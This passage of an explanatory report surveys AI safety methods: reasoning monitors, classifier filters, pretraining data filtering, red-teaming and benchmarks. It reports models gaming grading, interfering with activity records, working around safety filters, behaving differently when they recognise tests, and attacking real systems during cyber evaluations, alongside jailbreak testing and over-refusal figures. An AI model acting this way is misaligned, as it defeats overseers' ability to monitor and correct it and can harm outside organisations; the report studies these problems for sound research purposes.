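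Models' control over their reasoning doesn't rise steadily with each release. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, had more control than any model current in October 2026. Nobody noticed when it came out because the benchmark for measuring this did not exist yet. Developers may therefore miss a problem because they have no test for it.

Evaluation awareness also makes the reasoning harder to interpret. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. Remarks about being evaluated or monitored are useful to researchers, but they raise the possibility that the rest of the reasoning would be different if the model thought nobody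 was reading it.

The developers' own reports are consistent with AISI's. Google acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with records of their own activity, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that the agents successfully tampered with their reasoning.

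AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a long chain of reasoning to carry out. Monitoring is therefore better suited to catching complicated sabotage than biased hiring, which a model can hide more easily and carry out without long reasoning. But this advantage will shrink as models handle longer problems without writing out their reasoning, and AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Probes that read a model's activations are the obvious alternative, but current ones often fail on kinds of deception missing from their training examples.

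## Filtering training data, requests and answers

A filter does a simpler task than a chain-of-thought monitor. It classifies text as acceptable or unacceptable and blocks or removes what is unacceptable. A company can build one from any clear description of what to block, so the same kind of program can screen for insults or for help with weapons. Filtering therefore seems able to reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk, but the evidence differs a good deal between the two uses.

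### Where a filter can sit

A developer can filter the training data, the user's request or the model's answer.

Filtering the training data means deleting text on a subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns about it. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's other safeguards. Filtering also withholds the knowledge from people with a good use for it.

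A request filter checks what the user sends before the model replies. An answer filter checks the reply, often while the model is still writing it. Both work only while the developer controls access to the model. However, the developer can update them without retraining the model and can apply different rules to different users, so a verified virologist might get an answer that an unverified user would not.

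The written policy determines which harm a filter addresses. An abuse policy would cover threats and slurs. A self-harm policy would need to distinguish someone seeking a method from a nurse asking about overdoses, and the system might respond to a match with a crisis line instead of a refusal. A policy on sexual content involving children would block the material but allow advice on reporting it. A weapons policy would block help with restricted chemicals but allow school chemistry. The training and scoring can be the same in all four cases, but none of the studies below tested one filter on both abuse and weapons.

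### How a classifier reaches a verdict

Most current filters are classifiers, which are models trained to score text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. The developer first writes a "constitution", a list of what the filter should allow and what it should block. For chemistry, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the blocked list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. Without a detailed allowed list, the filter would block too much harmless text.

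The developer then collects examples. For hate speech, people usually label existing posts. For weapons, Anthropic uses a language model without safety training to write requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and add simulated attacks. The developer also includes many ordinary harmless requests to reduce false alarms.

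The developer then fine-tunes a language model on the examples. After each word fragment $t$ of an answer, the answer filter gives $p_t$, its estimate of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, training reduces

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y\log p_t + (1-y)\log(1-p_t)\,\big]$$

together with a second term that keeps the classifier good at predicting text. In a harmful answer, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and an estimate of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Every position counts, so the classifier learns to recognize a harmful answer early.

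Finally, the developer sets a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates for successive fragments are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.65, the answer stops at the third fragment. As with a monitor, a lower threshold catches more misuse but causes more false alarms.

### What happens when misuse is rare

Let $b$ be the share of requests that are bad, $d$ the share of bad requests the filter catches and $f$ the share of harmless requests it stops by mistake. The number of harmless requests stopped for each bad one caught is

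$$\frac{f\,(1-b)}{d\,b}$$

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is bad, and the filter catches 99% of bad requests and wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are bad and the filter catches 99 of them. It also stops about 50,000 harmless requests, or roughly 500 for each bad one caught. Catching all 100 would barely change that ratio, but wrongly stopping only 0.05% of harmless requests would reduce it to about 50 for each bad one caught.

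When the harm is common, a much smaller share of the messages the same filter stops are harmless. If 1 message in 100 is abusive, it stops one harmless message for every two abusive ones it catches. A developer screening for weapons therefore needs a far lower false-alarm rate than one screening for abuse, or a much stronger reason to accept false alarms.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for some users. If 2% of requests concern biology and all the false alarms fall on them, an average of 0.5% means that the filter blocks a quarter of harmless biology requests.

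### Anthropic's two generations of classifiers

Anthropic first tested a strict prototype by inviting 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model past its safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused many more harmless requests than later versions did.

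Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the more practical version that followed with its successor.

| | First generation | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 points more than without the filter | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The attack results aren't directly comparable, because the 4.4% comes from automated tests and the 198,000 attempts come from human red-teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the successor, counted only attempts by people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, which excludes people who were barely testing the system. A bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation, and nobody had found one against the successor when Anthropic published its results.

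Anthropic found the first generation's rise in refusals too small to distinguish from chance, and the successor's refusal rate is even lower. If the successor also caught 99% of misuse in the example above, it would stop about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one.

Most of the reduction in computing comes from checking in two stages. A probe of the model's activations, which takes little computing power, screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier that reads the request and answer together. Running a classifier of that kind on every conversation had cut successful attacks by more than half but increased computing by 50%. False alarms in the first stage also matter less, because the second stage rechecks them. If the first stage wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations and the second wrongly blocks 1% of those, only 0.05% of harmless conversations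 are blocked.

Anthropic ran these tests itself. They measure what paid testers could extract, which is a proxy for what someone planning an attack could do. Real cases are harder to evaluate. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) quotes a newspaper report on several cases in which Anthropic stopped scientists from using Claude for research that could have aided weapons development. Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate, so it is unclear whether these were successes or false alarms.

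### Wider margins for more capable models

A developer with a better classifier can refuse fewer harmless requests, or accept more refusals in exchange for extra safety. Anthropic accepted more refusals when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters block, and says this margin was much larger than at any earlier launch.

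At launch, Fable 5's filters blocked almost all biology questions. Blocked requests usually went to a less capable model, so people with harmless questions often got a weaker answer instead of none. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, mostly helping students and people with everyday health questions. That figure covers all biology switches, so it doesn't measure the share of harmless questions the filter still catches. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

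Over-refusal has also increased at times. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new one that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Fable 5.1, a later version, produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch but still more than the less capable Opus 5, as Anthropic acknowledged. So classifiers have become more precise, but Anthropic has had reason to block more with each more capable model.

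Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that its filters read files, search results and Claude's memory as well as the user's messages, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters block before the model has written anything.

According to its system card, Fable 5 had a filter that would deliberately weaken answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user (Fortune, 2026). Honesty training is supposed to remove this kind of deception. After strong criticism, Anthropic revised the system card to say that this safeguard no longer differed in kind from the others. Users now see a notice when the model switches.

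### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A model that never learned something cannot reveal it from memory, however the user asks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats.

A keyword search let through about 91% of documents without further review. The two-stage version of the filter sent documents with at least two listed terms to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples to distinguish threat-related text from ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the language model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword search caught, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

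To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of harmless biology related to weapons. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss in subjects other than biology, common sense or reading.

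Filtering's advantage was clearest when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million word fragments of threat-related text, more than ten times as much text as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Even harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text quickly broke one leading safeguard of that kind, but it left the filtered models unchanged. This fits the evidence that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it.

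This protection has limits. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, although suitable training text may be expensive to assemble. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried a similar approach at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported a 33% reduction in harmful capability. The model's score on the weapons test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing would score 25%, so the calculation is

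$$1-\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

The model had little knowledge of the subject to begin with, so a drop of 2.9 points amounted to a reduction of a third. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly, but overly strict filtering did harm, mainly to the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

Their experiment also shows why developers should test a filter by training a model on the data it keeps. The classifier that did best on computer-generated examples made the result worse when they added it as a second check, slightly raising the model's score on the weapons test. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the generated ones.

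Deleting whole documents discards useful text along with the dangerous parts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual words and word fragments, so an article on indoor farming that mentions salmonella could lose only a few words. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

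The largest filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology and not measurably worse in other subjects. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as this model with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. Matching a model trained with document filtering would take about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect in larger models. This is encouraging, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

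Filtering out too much training data can harm users, because the model may give false answers to ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still answered medical questions, and one answer described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. Refusal training can help. After it, the models with individual words removed from their training data refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in other refusals. However, the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

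Outsiders can't easily tell how far leading developers have taken data filtering. According to an OpenAI document quoted in Fortune (2025), the company filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

### Why removing toxic text works less well

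Developers have long filtered toxic text out of training data, with mixed results. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that this filtering made a model less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognizing it. Such a model would be worse at moderating content and might be harder to correct later.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model trained on toxic text is harder to correct. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, and tried several ways of making the models less toxic. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 100 on prompts that included toxic passages about 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people.

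| Toxicity score, lower is better | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on toxic text made the model more toxic if it was left uncorrected, but less toxic after any of the corrections tested. Li and colleagues think that a model with more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so steering can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities. Weak steering barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering reduced that ability more in the model trained on toxic text than in the model trained without it.

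They also tested resistance to attacks. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests against the model trained on toxic text and 46% against the one trained on clean text, a difference that could be due to chance. These were small models, and the benefit shrank once toxic text exceeded about 10%. A developer who releases a model without correction would also do better to train it on clean text.

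O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works on weapons knowledge but not reliably on toxicity because only the first depends on specialized facts. Facts about a pathogen are precise and appear in relatively few documents, so deleting those documents removes the facts, whereas a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words. Rathi and Radford's results are consistent with this explanation. A model can learn to refuse a subject by telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones, but that doesn't work for insults made of familiar words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviors.

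This distinction also matters for scheming. Chen and colleagues suggest that removing research papers on how AI systems could deceive or sabotage could make models less able and less inclined to do so, but they did not test this. Filtering might remove some technical knowledge of how oversight works. But an inclination to deceive seems more like toxicity than like a fact about a pathogen, so filtering's success with weapons knowledge gives little reason to expect it to reduce that inclination.

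### Whose speech the filters misread

Filters also make more mistakes about some people than about others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes the best-known evidence, a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues. In that study, hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who labeled the training examples, who became less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

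Filtering training data can carry this bias into a language model. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two 2021 papers, by Xu and colleagues and by Welbl and colleagues, which found that removing toxic text marginalized minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. A filter that flags the word "gay", for example, deletes ordinary writing by and about gay people along with abuse, so the model learns less about them.

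Sabadin and colleagues argue that these filters judge the words in a message rather than what the message does. In a 2021 test they describe, four classifiers got only about 18% to 40% right on sentences in which a group uses a former slur for itself, such as "We fought hard for queer rights". The classifiers were almost perfect on harmless swearing, probably because their training data contained plenty of it.

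Filters can also miss harmful messages that contain no offensive words. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" could come from an adult grooming a child, or from an older sibling planning a surprise. Adjusting the filter's threshold doesn't fix both missed harm and false alarms. For example, making a filter less sensitive to a dialect reduces false alarms for its speakers but also protects them less from abuse.

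Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages, from a simple word list to two current classifiers built on language models. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that resembled them. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages widened as systems improved. Counting only false alarms can hide this gap, because a system that hardly works in a language may flag very little in it and appear fair.

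They propose fixing this by training filters to recognize behavior, such as a request for secrecy or a demand for money, which should vary less between languages than vocabulary does. They have not shown that this works, because the test sets needed for harms such as grooming don't exist yet. Fable 5's launch filter had a similar fault, which Anthropic deliberately accepted. The filter blocked harmless biology questions because they resembled dangerous ones, and rewriting the policy around specific uses removed many of those blocks.

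### What screening costs in privacy

A filter that considers who is speaking and what they said earlier can be more accurate, but it has to read more of a private conversation. An automatic check need not store anything, and a filter on training data involves no user conversations. Since June 9, 2026, however, Anthropic has kept the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. According to its rules for these models, it then deletes them unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

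Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Someone could spread a dangerous project over dozens of questions that each look innocent, and a filter that keeps no record of earlier conversations would miss the pattern. Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes Anthropic as saying that these models need safeguards that cover a period of stored use instead of one request at a time.

The change mainly affected businesses, because Anthropic already stored conversations from consumer accounts. A law firm or hospital that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing could no longer use Fable 5 on those terms. Anthropic has since softened the rule. It plans to let such customers keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the models without Anthropic storing their data. These changes reduce what Anthropic holds,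 but once the new system is running, a record of the conversations will still exist.

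## Red-teaming and benchmarks

Red-teaming and benchmarks don't change what a system does, as training and filtering do, so they reduce harm only if someone who can retrain, restrict or withhold the model acts on the findings. OpenAI had little to act on before it released the flattering GPT-4o update, because none of its release checks measured sycophancy.

A developer can also run a relevant test and discount the result. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, but only one was trained on tasks meant to teach it when to stop. In these tasks, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees also found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers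 leaving out the tasks a mistake.

### From a threat to a retest

A red team starts by choosing a threat, meaning who could get hurt and how the system could hurt them. For a present harm, the threat might be a benefits chatbot that gives worse advice to people who write in a dialect. For a catastrophic risk, it might be an agent that leaves its sandbox, the computer environment meant to contain it. The team also decides in advance what counts as a failure.

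Testers next choose which version of the system to test. Testing a model without its filters or safety training shows what the underlying system can do, while testing the finished product shows what a user could get out of it. A developer needs both results to know how much depends on the safeguards and whether they work.

In human red-teaming, people such as weapons specialists, speakers of the relevant dialect or paid members of the public try to make the system fail. They can notice problems that nobody had listed, but they are slow and expensive. In automated red-teaming, one model plays the user and often makes up the results of the target system's actions, while another model scores the transcript. This makes it easy to run the same scenario hundreds of times with small variations, but the scoring model can misjudge a transcript and the made-up results may be unconvincing.

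When a red-teaming attempt succeeds, the team repeats it, reads the transcripts and judges how serious the failure is. The developer can then retrain the model, change its instructions, add a filter or remove its access to a tool. The retest should include the original attempt and new variations on it, because a fix that only blocks the tested wording leaves the fault in place. It should also include harmless requests, since a crude fix can make the model refuse those too.

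A clean retest proves less than it seems to. If a failure occurs independently in a share $p$ of attempts, the chance of seeing none in $n$ attempts is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model fails on 1% of red-teaming attempts, a test of 300 attempts will find no failures about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 attempts, which is feasible for a program but not for a panel of experts. The attempts also need to resemble the ones that would cause failures in real use.

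Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its grading. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as exploitable grading, and put each flagged task back only after repairing it. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

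### What one release report contains

Developers publish many of their test results in the system cards that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two levels of protection. Fable, the public version, has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is for vetted users.

The card covers bias in a chapter on safeguards, alongside harmful requests, child safety and mental health. The tests there measure political even-handedness and include the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which covers nine kinds of group stereotype.

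Anthropic reports sycophancy elsewhere, in its alignment assessments. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, it reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Checking whether these responses have increased is useful because a model can stop flattering people by becoming unpleasant to them.

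In misuse tests, Mythos 5.1 mishandled single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

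The card assesses loss of control using simulated scenarios and records of real use inside the company. In an automated audit of its behavior, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Monitoring of internal use found that it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs examined. According to Anthropic, it did this to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. The model was among the best Anthropic had tested at completing a hidden side task without detection, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

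Some of these results affected what Anthropic did. Along with the weapons judgment, Anthropic decided to keep Fable 5's biology filters on Fable 5.1. It also widened the safety margin of its cybersecurity filters because the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessors. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but because of a series of incidents during testing, not any score in the card.

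Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some respects at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai, its own website, and said it was also working on the problem in training. The new instructions would not automatically protect people using the model through another company's product.

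Other results led to no clear decision. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough on a test of running influence campaigns to suggest a dangerous ability to manipulate people. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to show differences between models and because it used simulated people. The card's executive summary also doesn't link any change to a bias score, which is consistent with most companies' safety frameworks having no triggers for discrimination.

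### Whether safety benchmarks measure more than ability

A model may do well on a safety benchmark simply because it is generally capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety.

They began with 12 tests of ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and the scores of 26 chat models on each. They rescaled every test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the set of weights that makes the weighted total vary as much as possible from model to model. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on test $j$ and $w_j$ is that test's weight, the model's ability is

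$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\,w_j \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j^2 = 1$$

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. Llama 3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Finally, they ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Without ties, the measure they used, Spearman's correlation, is

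$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 by ability and 1, 3, 2 and 4 by safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite ones give −1.

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.40 as low. The average correlation between ability tests was 0.675, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another ability test. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model.

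| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, when the text gives the answer | Stereotypes | 0.77 |
| BBQ, when the text leaves it open | Stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Winogender | Gender bias | 0.76 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal decisions, such as on loans | 0.33 |
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
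| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Seeking power in text-based games | −0.46 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 0.89 |

Among the measures of present harms, truthfulness and two of the bias measures rose with ability, while the other three bias measures correlated only weakly with it. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. Results can depend heavily on a benchmark's details, as with the two versions of BBQ. In the easier version, the passage states which of two people did something, so the model only has to read carefully. In the other, the passage doesn't say, so the model has to admit that it can't tell, and it may fall back on a stereotype instead. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting the easier version as a safety result.

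The benchmarks related to catastrophic risk also differed in how their scores changed with ability. Researchers use GPQA and QuALITY to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do, but the scores measure how well a model answers exam questions, so they rise with ability. More capable models scored worse on power-seeking in games, although the scores varied little between models. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models, so it can be sizable even when the differences in score are too small to matter.

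Ren and colleagues describe negative correlations, such as the one for sycophancy, as low because a developer can't improve those scores just by building a more capable model. That is true, but the correlation of −0.67 for sycophancy means that, in these models, the more capable ones tended to flatter more.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One measure of it, called root-mean-square calibration error, correlated with accuracy at only 0.20. Another common measure, the Brier score, correlated at 0.955. For a yes-or-no question it is the average of

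$$(p-y)^2$$

where $p$ is the confidence in the answer and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time has a Brier score of 0.21. One that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, and lower is better. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference comes from accuracy.

These correlations come from older models, with Llama 3 among the best in the study, and could differ among the models of late 2026. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random scores would have one too. Improvement on a benchmark with a high correlation can still be valuable. If a more capable model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are better off, whatever the reason.

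When a safety benchmark correlates highly with general ability, a higher score is weaker evidence that a safety method worked. If a developer releases a larger model with new honesty training and its TruthfulQA score rises, the increase in size may explain all of the rise. To credit the training, the developer would need to compare the same model with and without it, or show that the model is more truthful than others of equal ability.

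### From a score to a harm

Later work has examined what benchmarks leave out. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only known risks with prepared triggers, such as fixed prompts about demographic groups. Another 33 search for new versions of known risks, often with automated red-teaming. Only two look for unanticipated kinds of failure. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

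Most of these benchmarks also ignore how serious a failure is. In 166 of them, the main or only result is a pass rate or equivalent. Just 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. A model that mildly insults one user and a model that encourages another to commit suicide could therefore get the same score.

A pass rate also leaves out how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the two:

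$$\text{exposure} = (1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{share of real requests}$$

They did this for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using estimates from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Its failure rate was about twice as high for hate or toxicity, and those requests were nearly three times as common, so the estimated exposure was about six times as high, at 7 per 100,000 requests compared with 1. These estimates don't account for severity, and a single bad answer about self-harm could matter more than many toxic jokes.

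In a second example, Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused an injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol because it has a much larger share of young users, although the burden per conversation was somewhat higher for Claude. These are rough estimates based on survey data and assumed usage, and Yu and colleagues stress that they are not counts of injured people. Still, they show why a regulator and a developer might rank the same two models differently.

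This kind of calculation is much harder for catastrophic risk. Nobody has a good estimate of how many users are seriously trying to build a weapon, or how likely they would be to succeed with a chatbot's help. The possible harm is also so large that a small error in either number would greatly change the result. For present harms, researchers can replace guesses with data from real use, so they have less excuse for reporting only a pass rate.

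Many researchers know that their tests have these weaknesses. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The experts generally agreed that the field needs more evidence about how AI affects people, but many lacked the time, money or participants to collect it. One interviewee complained that "people have this obsession with a single metric". Bo and colleagues argue that benchmarks and simulated users are quicker and cheaper to use but less valid. The interviewees had volunteered to talk about studying people, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than most experts.

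### Tests that don't resemble real use

Tests in unrealistic settings can miss faults. Of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review, 143 rely on a single exchange, although people often talk to a chatbot for hours and an agent may take thousands of steps. Models that treated job applicants fairly in simple prompts stopped doing so when the prompts included a real company's details. Ordinary test questions also missed conditional misalignment, which appears only in certain contexts.

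An unrealistic setting can also exaggerate a fault. An automated auditor that keeps trying to make a model misbehave will produce a higher failure rate than ordinary users would. A test may force a choice that rarely comes up, such as whether to cheat on an impossible task or fail it. Failure rates from such tests are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often models will fail in ordinary use.

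A model may also react to an unrealistic setting because it recognizes the setting as a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internal activity in each transcript of a behavioral audit, and a judge scored the signs of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

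cheema objects that the card says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection matters because awareness can change a score even when a model's behavior in each situation stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognizes and 5% of those it doesn't. If it recognizes 43% of them, its overall rate is

$$0.43\times1\% + 0.57\times5\% \approx 3.3\%$$

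If its successor behaves identically but recognizes 80%, the rate falls to 1.8%. The developer would report that misbehavior had almost halved, although users would notice no difference.

Evaluation awareness can also affect tests of present harm. Sonnet 5's card reports less sycophancy but significantly more written remarks about being evaluated. The lower sycophancy may be real, but a model that recognizes a sycophancy test could also give the answer the testers want. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its misalignment analysis.

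### When a safety test did the damage

In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations while taking tests meant to measure a catastrophic risk. Anthropic tests whether its models could carry out serious cyberattacks so that it can prepare safeguards before release. In these exercises, a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models run without the filters that normally block attacks, so that Anthropic can see what they are capable of.

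Anthropic discovered the problem only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, in transcripts the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

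The test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the exercises. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. When Claude had trouble with the fictional target, or saw a way around it, it attacked real ones.

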